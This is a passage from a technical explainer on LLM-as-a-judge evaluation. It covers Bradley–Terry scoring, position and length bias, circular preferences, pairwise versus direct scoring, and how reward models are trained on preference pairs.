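If every p' is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary model. A p' of 0.55 moves two scores slightly apart, while a p' of 0.95 moves them much further apart.

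The main benefit is that fewer comparisons are enough. SummEval has 16 summaries per article, which makes 240 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders. The table shows average rank correlations with human scores from all 240 comparisons and from a random 48.

| Judge | Share of wins, 48 | Product of experts, 48 | Share of wins, 240 | Product of experts, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.308 | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
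| Mistral 7B | 0.297 | 0.332 | 0.381 | 0.377 |
| FlanT5 3B | 0.341 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.443 |

With the full set of comparisons, counting wins worked about as well as the product of experts. With a fifth of them, the product of experts kept most of its accuracy, while counting wins lost much of its accuracy.

Liusie and colleagues also found a way to judge each pair in only one order. Over many random pairs, a judge without position bias should give the first slot an average probability of 0.5. Llama 2 7B gave it 0.78 and Mistral 7B gave it 0.51. The method converts this average into a bias term and includes it in the fit. This improved Llama's results greatly and barely changed Mistral's. For the same number of calls, using one order with the bias term worked about as well as using both orders, since the saved calls went to new pairs.

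Using a judge's probabilities can also make its scores worse. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared soft fitting, which uses the probabilities, with hard fitting, which rounds each one to a win or a loss. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rank correlation with human coherence scores was 0.448 with soft fitting and 0.514 with hard fitting. If a judge's probabilities contradict one another, rounding removes some of the noise. With eight judges combined, much of the noise averaged out and soft fitting did better, with a correlation of 0.494 compared with 0.473 across all four SummEval criteria.

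They then gave each judge its own reliability setting, which the program estimates from the comparisons without human labels, so that judges with consistent preferences get more influence. This raised the combined correlation slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The method needs token probabilities, which restricted the study to open models, and it can't remove a bias that most of the judges share.

### Position bias that looks like poor judgment

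The reliability setting has another weakness. Averaging the two orders shrinks a biased judge's preferences, so the judge appears less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived the size of the effect. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about

1 − D², where D = tanh(κ/2)

D is the chance of choosing the first slot minus the chance of choosing the second when both answers are equally good. In the example with a κ of 0.8, D is 0.38 and the factor is 0.86, which reduces a difference of 0.4 to 0.34. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the sensitivity remains.

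The formula closely predicted the results for real judges. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions and estimated its sensitivity on another, with and without a position term. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.99. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was 0.356 without the term and 0.672 with it. Most judges lose much less. In a separate test that averaged both orders, the median judge kept 93% of its adjusted sensitivity and Llama 4 Scout kept 54%.

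OSCAR fits all the judges together. The log-odds that judge k prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

γ_k (s_a − s_b) + κ_k + a length term + a family term

where γ_k is the judge's sensitivity. The length term covers a preference for longer or shorter answers, and the family term covers a preference for answers from the judge's own family of models.

The position term accounted for most of the improvement in predictions. The researchers reanalyzed 65,208 judgments from four datasets and measured log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions. Adding position reduced the loss on unseen questions by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, the loss fell from 0.5206 to 0.4366, and adding length and family as well lowered it only to 0.4363.

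Accounting for position also changed some conclusions. Mixtral 8x7B ranked 15th of 20 judges on one dataset, but was the second least sensitive when the position term was left out. A developer relying on that result might have dropped it. On MT-Bench, adding the term changed the top chatbot from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which matched the ranking from human votes. Still, OSCAR is much better at predicting judges than at bringing them closer to people. The MT-Bench change was a single swap among six chatbots, and the position term improved predictions of the human votes only slightly, from a log loss of 0.5687 to 0.5604.

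### Quality and a liking for length

Judges often prefer longer answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026) that a judge's verdicts alone can't separate this preference from real quality when each answer has its own score and one fixed length. In that case, adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model and subtracting it can't correct the bias without other information.

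Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time after correction for order. One explanation is that the long answer is better by 1 and the judge gives no weight to length. Another is that the answers are equally good and the judge adds 1 for length. Both explanations predict the 73% rate. In a larger set of answers, raising the quality of every long answer by some amount and lowering the judge's bonus for length by the same amount always leaves every prediction unchanged.

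Swapping the order reveals κ because it changes the answers' positions but not the answers themselves. It can't reveal a preference for longer answers, because swapping doesn't change which answer is longer. More comparisons don't help. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the best fit was equally good to four decimal places for every strength of length bias tested, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

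A program that claims to remove length bias must therefore assume something about how length relates to quality. The usual assumption is that they are unrelated, so any link between length and winning counts as bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on answers where this was true by design. Each set had 30 short texts about the Moon, each made of six true or false statements, and a text's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. Some texts also had an impressive but empty clause after each statement. Five texts in each set were fully correct, and top-k recall was the share of these five that ranked in the top five.

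| Judge | Estimated κ | Recall without length correction | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The correction helped weaker judges that strongly favored the empty clauses, but most of the stronger judges didn't need it. On a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 because the program sometimes treated real quality as bias. It also lowered recall on real texts, from 0.52 to 0.43 on SummEval, where human raters tended to prefer longer summaries.

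Correcting for order didn't solve the length problem. Recall, averaged over the biased judges, was 0.61 both for plain win counts and for a majority vote over the two orders.

The κ column also suggests that position bias changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none on the Moon texts but strongly favored the second slot on the summaries in *BayesJudge*. A user therefore has to estimate κ again for each task and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly favored the first slot and still found all five of the best texts, so position bias needn't spoil a ranking when the judge is given every pair in both orders.

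One of two ways to get the missing information is to write the same content in a short and a long version and give both the same quality score. When the judge compares them, quality cancels out, leaving only κ and the judge's length bias. This works for texts that the tester can rewrite, but it measures the effect of the added wording, which may differ from the effect of length in naturally written answers.

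The other way is to collect a few trusted labels and use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the plain scores do. With ten or more labeled pairs, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, although the data are consistent with it failing on up to 6% of the sets. Even with 40 labels, though, it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was misleading.

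OSCAR can estimate a length term because it scores chatbots, whose answers vary in length from question to question. But if a chatbot's longer answers really are better, the term will include some of that quality. The family term can fail completely. Suppose all the judges and chatbots come from two families, and the first family's chatbots are better. If judges from both families favor the second family's chatbots, their bias can cancel out the difference in quality, and the verdicts then look the same as those of unbiased judges comparing equally good chatbots. Adding a judge from a third family can make it possible to tell the two cases apart.

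### Anchoring the scores to human comparisons

DIAL combines many LLM comparisons with a small number of human ones. It first estimates the items' scores and each judge's position bias, κ. Cai and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of comparisons allow this. Showing a single pair in both orders is enough to reveal κ if the other comparisons connect all the items. κ can also be found if the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, because adding the three log-odds cancels the quality differences and leaves 3κ. A test that always puts the new chatbot first and an older one second can't reveal κ, because the same results would appear if the judge had no position bias and every new chatbot were better by κ.

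DIAL then separates what the judges agree on from where they differ. In its simplest form, it assumes that human scores equal the judges' consensus scores multiplied by a constant. For 20 chatbots, it then has to estimate only that constant from the human comparisons, instead of 19 numbers. This assumption may be wrong, so DIAL also lets the human data change the scores directly. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weight would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

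The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. When they showed 95% of pairs in one order only, a pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL stayed stable. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots, DIAL gave good rankings from small numbers of human comparisons. A fit to the human data alone needed about 800 comparisons before it reliably had a solution. With 3,200 human comparisons, a rival calibration method did slightly better than DIAL, so DIAL is most useful when human labels are scarce.

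### The cost of comparing everything

Scoring 100 items directly takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. For 1,000 items, the numbers are 1,000 and 999,000.

Few people need to compare every possible pair. Liusie and colleagues tested the product of experts on about 1,050 stories and found that roughly 2% of the possible comparisons were enough. With Llama 2 7B as the judge, ten comparisons per story gave a rank correlation of 0.414 with human coherence scores, and 50 gave 0.416. Even ten comparisons per story require at least ten times as many calls as scoring each story once.

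Leaderboards often use fewer judge calls by comparing every chatbot with one fixed baseline and ranking them by win rate. The number of pairings then grows in proportion to the number of chatbots, rather than with its square. But the ranking depends on the choice of baseline if the judge's preferences are inconsistent with one another.

### Preferences that run in circles

Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for violations on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for chatbots. The researchers took three chatbots at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge broke this rule, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

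| Chatbots in the set | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced circles at close to the 25% rate that random picks would give, largely because of position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed with the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, but it still produced some circles even when none of its verdicts changed with the order. It may have used different standards for different pairs, for example choosing A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for detail.

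Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, probably because averaging left most of its preferences close to 0.5, where small errors decide the winner. Among changes to the prompt, a checklist helped slightly, step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more circular preferences, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing the contradictory preferences from a judge's training data instead.

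The circles disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, one chatbot tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The first chatbot should then have matched that rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Such differences are enough to change the order of chatbots with close scores. When each of 20 chatbots served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

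One proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. Switching from a fixed baseline to this method raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, with both methods adjusted for answer length. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, rose from 0.821 to 0.863. The length adjustment had a larger effect, raising the fixed-baseline correlation from 0.814 to 0.950.

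A full tournament of 20 chatbots has 190 pairings instead of 19. To save calls, the researchers also designed a tournament that works like a binary search. Each new chatbot meets an opponent near its current estimated score, and the result decides the next opponent. On a leaderboard of 20, a new chatbot needs five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

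A tournament makes a ranking less dependent on one opponent, but it can't make the judge's preferences consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match.

### Scores relative to the set

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. Programs therefore usually set the average to zero. The best of ten dull travel posts can then get the same score as the best of ten excellent ones, and adding better posts to a set lowers the scores of the old ones. The gaps between the old posts' scores stay the same if the judge's preferences fit the model, but if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even the order of the old posts may change.

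A user can make scores from separate sets of texts comparable by including the same few reference texts in each set. The comparison still doesn't show whether a text is good enough unless someone has decided what scores the reference texts deserve.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, note that a comparison can't show that both options are bad, and they propose fitting comparisons and direct scores together. Their model assumes each chatbot has one underlying ability that explains both its wins and its grades. The comparisons help separate chatbots of similar ability, and the grades fix where the whole group belongs on the scale. In simulations with 30 chatbots, the combined model usually needed fewer judgments than win rates or average grades to recover the true ranking. The model has terms for position bias and for how harsh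 each judge is, but none for shifts caused by changing the score range or the rubric's layout.

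## What side-by-side comparison makes worse

Showing a judge each pair in both orders removes much of its position bias, but does not remove its preference for features of the answers themselves, such as an assertive tone. Some studies have found that preferences of this kind affect comparisons more than direct scores, so comparing answers does not always make grading more reliable.

### Distractor features

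*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "distractor feature" for a property that appeals to a judge but is irrelevant to the criterion in the prompt. Suppose a judge has to decide which of two travel posts better follows a set of formatting rules, and both follow every rule. The correct verdict is a tie. But if one post sounds more confident, that may be the most visible difference between them, and a judge looking for a winner may pick that post because of it. A judge that scores each post separately can check it against the rules.

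A simple model of the comparison, in the style of Bradley–Terry, is

log-odds that A wins = (q_A − q_B) + δ(f_A − f_B)

Here q is how well an answer meets the criterion, f is the strength of the distractor feature, and δ is the weight the judge gives that feature. If the two answers meet the criterion equally well, the first term is zero and even a small δ determines which answer is more likely to win.

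This doesn't explain why direct scoring would do better, since a bias toward confident answers could raise direct scores too. Seeing the answers together may increase δ by making the contrast in tone more noticeable, in which case comparison really is more biased. Or δ may be the same in both formats, but direct scores are too coarse to show its effect.

Tripathi and colleagues tested four open judges with three distractors: an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered prompts that each contained a question and three formatting rules, then rewrote its answers to add a distractor. The judges had to consider only the rules, which both versions were meant to follow. They either compared the two versions in both orders, with a tie allowed, or scored each from 1 to 7.

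The other experiment used pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, had another model add a distractor to the losing answer, and checked whether the judge now preferred that answer. The model adding the distractor had to leave mistakes in place. For example, one answer to a puzzle about bus passengers gives 15 when the correct number is 38, and the assertive version describes 15 as "indisputable".

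| Judge | Preference changed, direct scoring | Preference changed, comparison | Ties on matched answers, direct scoring | Ties on matched answers, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 33% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 38% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 38% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9% | 32% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the rewriting changed the judge's preference in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of direct scorings. The three features had almost equal effects, and the rewriting affected large judges about as much as small ones. The judges could have called a tie in every comparison of the matched answers, but they rarely did.

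Some of the 35% may not be bias. MT-Bench doesn't judge answers on a single criterion that would make tone irrelevant, so a more courteous or expert-sounding answer might deserve some credit. The study also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so rewording alone may account for some of the changes.

The matched answers weren't always equal either. One prompt, about the weather in the Arctic, forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the paper's example of an assertive answer to it uses "no" twice. A judge should therefore pick the original in that pair.

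### Do coarse scores explain the difference?

A judge that gave every answer the same score would never change its preference and would call every matched pair a tie, so it would look perfectly robust in both experiments despite being useless.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that many models gave every text the same score. Their direct scores therefore had a kappa of zero with human preferences, which is partly why neither direct scoring nor side-by-side comparison was consistently better. When a model varied its scores, direct scoring could be clearly better. Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.353 for coherence with direct scoring and 0.245 with comparison.

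The tie rates in the table raise the same suspicion. Tripathi and colleagues describe their direct scores as means of the score distribution. Such means would almost never be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. If an answer's mean score is 6.1 and its assertive version's is 6.4, rounding both to 6 hides the judge's bias toward the assertive version.

Ties in direct scoring can also hide real differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two side by side. Direct scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparison did so on only 3.9%. According to the dataset's reference scores, one answer was better in about 87% of the direct-scoring ties, and comparison identified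 it in 78.5% of those cases.

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether direct scoring can resist distractors and still recognize better answers, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a good answer that followed all three rules and worse ones that broke one, two or three of them. It then made only the worse answers more assertive. Before this change, both side-by-side comparison and direct scoring usually ranked the good answer higher, especially when the other answer broke several rules. Afterwards, comparison became much less accurate, mainly when the worse answer broke one or two rules, while direct scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

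A judge that gave everything the same score would have failed this test, so coarse scores can't be the whole explanation. The same judges also let tone outweigh a broken rule more often when comparing than when scoring, which suggests that comparison itself gives tone more weight.

But the test covers only one distractor feature and faults that are easy to count. If a broken rule lowers a score by two points on a seven-point scale, an assertive tone that adds 0.3 points can't make up for it. The objection still applies to smaller differences, such as those between two decent travel posts.

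A further test shows that a scoring format can resist distractors and still be inaccurate. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench under each format, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked more assertive. With comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. With direct scoring, the ranks shifted less, but the initial ranking was probably wrong, since it placed GPT-4, which human voters put first, among the lowest three.

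### Misleading answers and separate analyses

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the formats on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. For direct scoring, they used the mean of the score distribution, which largely avoids coarse scores. They also tested the judges on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers.

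| Judge | Misleading answers, direct scoring | Misleading answers, comparison | Ordinary answers, direct scoring | Ordinary answers, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Direct scoring was more accurate on the misleading answers for all four judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy when comparing answers was 36.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so seeing both answers drew it toward the wrong one. Direct scoring's advantage was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 2 for GPT-4o, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may lose little accuracy from comparison on pairs like these, although the study doesn't include any of them.

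On ordinary answers, side-by-side comparison was 5 to 17 points more accurate than direct scoring. For this part of the test, Jeong and colleagues used the scores that the judges wrote instead of the means, and ties between those scores probably lowered direct scoring's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used means, the gap for GPT-4o on RewardBench was much smaller.

Jeong and colleagues explain the errors on misleading answers with an analogy. An interviewer choosing between two engineering candidates may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has better technical skills. To see whether the judges had overlooked the flaws, the researchers asked them for the strengths and weaknesses of each answer and read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but had given it too little weight.

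Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyze each answer in a separate prompt, then compare the two using both analyses. This resembles the written reflection that Zarei and colleagues used against position bias. PRePair raised accuracy on the misleading answers from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o.

Keeping the analyses separate was important for the weaker judges. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the same kind of analysis while seeing both answers, its accuracy was only 68.7%. PRePair slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary answers, from 67.2% to 64.1%, so the method is most useful when misleading answers are likely. It needs one extra call per answer, but a user can reuse each analysis, so comparing ten answers in all 45 pairs takes only ten analyses.

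### Winners with nearly equal scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* claims that comparison can create a preference between answers that the judge rates as equal in quality. Its two judges compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, but the judges still frequently picked a winner.

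The judges may have detected a difference even though the gaps were small. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so a better answer had little room to score higher. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 50 scores in each average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 if the two answers to every question were equally good. The observed gaps were about two and almost four times as large.

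The paper's significance test found no difference, but it only measured whether one model's answers scored higher overall. It would also find no difference if a judge clearly preferred the first model on half the questions and the second on the other half.

The results still support reporting direct scores alongside comparisons, as the paper recommends. A judge replies "A" whether it prefers that answer by 0.2 points or by 4, and a reader who sees only the winner may assume the difference is large.

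### Tests that favor comparison

Landesberg's study gives the strongest evidence for comparison. When picking the better of two answers, GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice with direct scoring and 61.2% with comparison. Its comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the answers' reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and these raised the overall results. Comparison didn't always help when the judge had to choose the best of four answers with a limited number of calls. The study didn't add distractor features to the answers, so it can't show how often those features would have changed the verdicts.

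*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, by Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), tested whether comparison helps place texts on a scale. Language models judged how much fear of immigration people expressed in survey answers, how negative campaign ads were, and how much members of the US Congress grandstanded in hearings. The reference scores came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons.

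Comparison did better than the scores from 1 to 9 that the models wrote. Those scores bunched around a few numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most ads a 1 or an 8. But when the researchers used the mean of the score distribution instead, direct scoring usually matched or beat comparison. The table shows rank correlations with the reference scores when the prompt included five examples.

| Texts | Qwen2.5 72B, comparison | Qwen2.5 72B, direct mean | Llama 3.1 8B, comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, direct mean |
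|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Negative ads | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Human raters in earlier work were more reliable when they compared texts than when they scored them, but the models were not. Direct scoring put the texts in a better order. For both models, however, comparison gave more accurate distances between texts for fear of immigration and grandstanding, though not for negative ads. A researcher who wants to know how much more fear one survey answer expresses than another may therefore prefer comparison.

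The mean also has a limit. Llama 3.3 70B was so confident in its scores that averaging barely changed them, and they remained bunched.

The ranking of judges can also differ between the two formats. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 recent judges on pairs of conversations about a reference document, with a single flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judges compared the two conversations in one format and scored each from 1 to 10 in the other. The two rankings of the judges had a rank correlation of 0.809, so they were similar but not identical.

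Tang and colleagues consider comparison better for telling judges apart, but direct scoring showed how strongly each judge reacted to a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. These results are about how to rank judges and don't show that comparison produces more correct verdicts.

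### When each format has the advantage

Direct scoring is better when a judge can check a criterion by reading one answer alone, as with formatting rules or required facts. It is also safer when the answers come from a system that can gain by pleasing the judge, such as one being trained or ranked on a leaderboard. The case for direct scoring is stronger with small judges, which often did better with it in tests by Wang and colleagues.

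Comparison works best when a capable judge has to choose between answers of similar overall quality and the user doesn't need a grade. Its advantage is largest when the judge's written scores often tie and the user can't see the probabilities behind them. If the probabilities are available, using them to calculate a mean score takes less compute and may work just as well.

Pairs that tie under direct scoring are the difficult case. Landesberg's results suggest that a comparison will usually identify the better answer, while Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that it may pick the more assertive one. Either can happen, depending on whether the answers differ in quality.

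A user can measure the risk by rewriting a sample of answers in a more assertive tone, without changing their content, and having the judge compare each rewrite with its original in both orders. If the judge rates most of these pairs as ties, tone is unlikely to decide its close comparisons. If it usually picks the assertive version, the user should leave tied answers as ties or try separate analyses before the comparison.

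## How a scorer is trained on pairs

A trained scorer learns from comparisons, then grades one text at a time. The order of two answers can't affect its scores, but errors in the training comparisons can still affect them.

### One number per text

Developers turn a language model into a scorer by replacing its output layer. The new layer takes the model's list of numbers for the last token, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results to get the score. The original layer used the same list to compute a logit for every possible next token. The last token is used because, under causal attention, only that token's numbers can depend on the whole text.

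The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design. When the scorer grades chatbots, its input is the user's request followed by one answer. The scorer in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train reasoning models, started from a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It was trained on human preference pairs in one pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results.

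### The loss and one update

For each preference pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is the scorer's output and σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is small when the scorer puts the better text well ahead.

Suppose a reader preferred one travel post to another, and the scorer gives them 1.0 and 0.6.

| | Better post | Worse post | Gap | Probability | Loss |
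|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the pair | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
| Afterwards | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.241 |
| Afterwards, with 10 added to both | 11.5 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.241 |

As the third row shows, the zero point has no meaning, just as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

The force of an update is 1 minus the probability. The force was 0.401 before this update and is 0.214 after it. If the scorer had the two posts in the wrong order with a gap of 2, the force would be 0.881. Pairs that the scorer gets wrong or only just gets right therefore change it the most.

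The loss pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal force, but in the example one rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.4. The changes can differ because training adjusts the scores indirectly, by changing weights that the scores of all texts depend on. The scores of other posts shift for the same reason.

When a label is all or nothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and no gap is ever wide enough. That makes it easy for a scorer to become overconfident about its training pairs, and most developers stop after one pass. A label can also be a probability p that the first text is better. The loss is then

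−p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(gap))

With p = 0.8, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39 and rises beyond it, so a slight preference produces a small gap.

### Learning from texts compared only once

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives every item its own score, which requires many comparisons per item. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites Chatbot Arena, where 130 chatbots took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A typical answer in a scorer's training data appears in only one comparison, so a separate score for each answer would reflect little more than whether it won.

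Scorers avoid this problem because they compute each score from the text. If posts with specific place names tend to win, the scorer can learn to raise the score of any post that has them, including posts nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can approach the true preference probabilities as the number of pairs grows, and recover the underlying scores up to a constant. The proof assumes that such scores exist and that they vary smoothly with the features of the text. The scorer can still learn to reward features that win for the wrong reasons.

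### What reading one text removes

Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers. The scorer computes each one without seeing the other answer, so it cannot favor an answer for its position. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of r(A) − r(B), so the swap-flip rate is zero by construction. Scoring the answers separately also removes the side-by-side contrast that makes a difference in tone more noticeable, although the scorer may still have learned to give higher scores to an assertive tone.

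A scorer outputs a number directly, without choosing from a list of digits or rubric options. It therefore avoids two biases that an LLM judge may have, overusing the digit 4 and favoring the last option in a rubric. However, a standard scorer is less flexible, because it needs new training pairs for a new criterion, whereas a user can give an LLM judge a new criterion by editing the prompt.

The scorer gives the same text the same score on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences that a server's batch size can cause. This is because it computes the score without sampling or writing an explanation.

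Exact ties are rare because the output can take so many values, so a user who always picks the higher score will act on differences that mean nothing. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers about why leaves change color. One is short and correct, while the other is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". A scorer called FsfairX rated the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

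That gap corresponds to a probability of 0.504, almost a coin toss. It also equals 1/64, the smallest step between numbers of this size in bfloat16, a low-precision format that many models use. If FsfairX ran in that format, the two scores were as close as they could be without tying. It would be better to set a minimum gap and treat anything smaller as a tie.

### What the loss leaves open

The zero point of a scorer trained on pairs has no meaning, so a positive score doesn't show that a text is good enough. An outcome reward model can provide that threshold because it is trained on single answers labeled correct or incorrect. Its output can be converted to a probability that the answer is correct, with an output of 0 corresponding to 50%. This training requires correctness labels, which nobody has for travel posts.

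Scores for different requests may not be comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a separate constant to the scores for each prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. If both texts in every training pair answer the same request, adding 5 points to every answer to the Hawaii request and subtracting 2 from every answer to a math question wouldn't change the loss. In practice the same weights score all the answers, which makes large shifts less likely, but a score of 3 for a travel post doesn't necessarily indicate the same quality as a 3 for a proof.

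Comparing answers to different requests would remove this freedom, because the constants would no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues argue that such pairs can make better training data than pairs of answers to the same request. They are harder to label, though, because someone has to decide which answer meets its own request better, for example when one is a post and the other is a proof.

A scorer can also be sensitive to order within the text, because it is still a transformer with causal attention and position encoding. Moving the best paragraph from the beginning to the end may change the score. If the input contains two answers, position bias can also return. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) uses a scorer that reads both answers but outputs a single number, so it runs the scorer in both orders and subtracts one result from the other. It uses this design because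 the scorer agreed with human preferences more often than one that read each answer alone.

Some scorers receive several answers in one input during training but not in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes putting a prompt and its two or three answers into one row, in random order, to save computation. The paper calls this an approximation to scoring the answers separately and reports no loss of accuracy.

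### Rankings without circles

If a scorer puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C, because the score gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some set of scores reproduces the preference probabilities exactly if, and only if, the log-odds of those probabilities add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

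Forcing a scorer to be consistent helps when the circular preferences in its training data are mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo's circular preferences came largely from position bias, and a scorer trained on many such verdicts could average out much of that bias.

Real preferences can be circular too, even if no individual is inconsistent. Consider three readers with different tastes:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
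|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three readers compare texts A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) examines scorers trained on pooled preferences like these. As with a single judge's circular preferences, the best fit gives all three texts the same score. Training separate scorers for different groups of readers would avoid this, but would give no single ranking.

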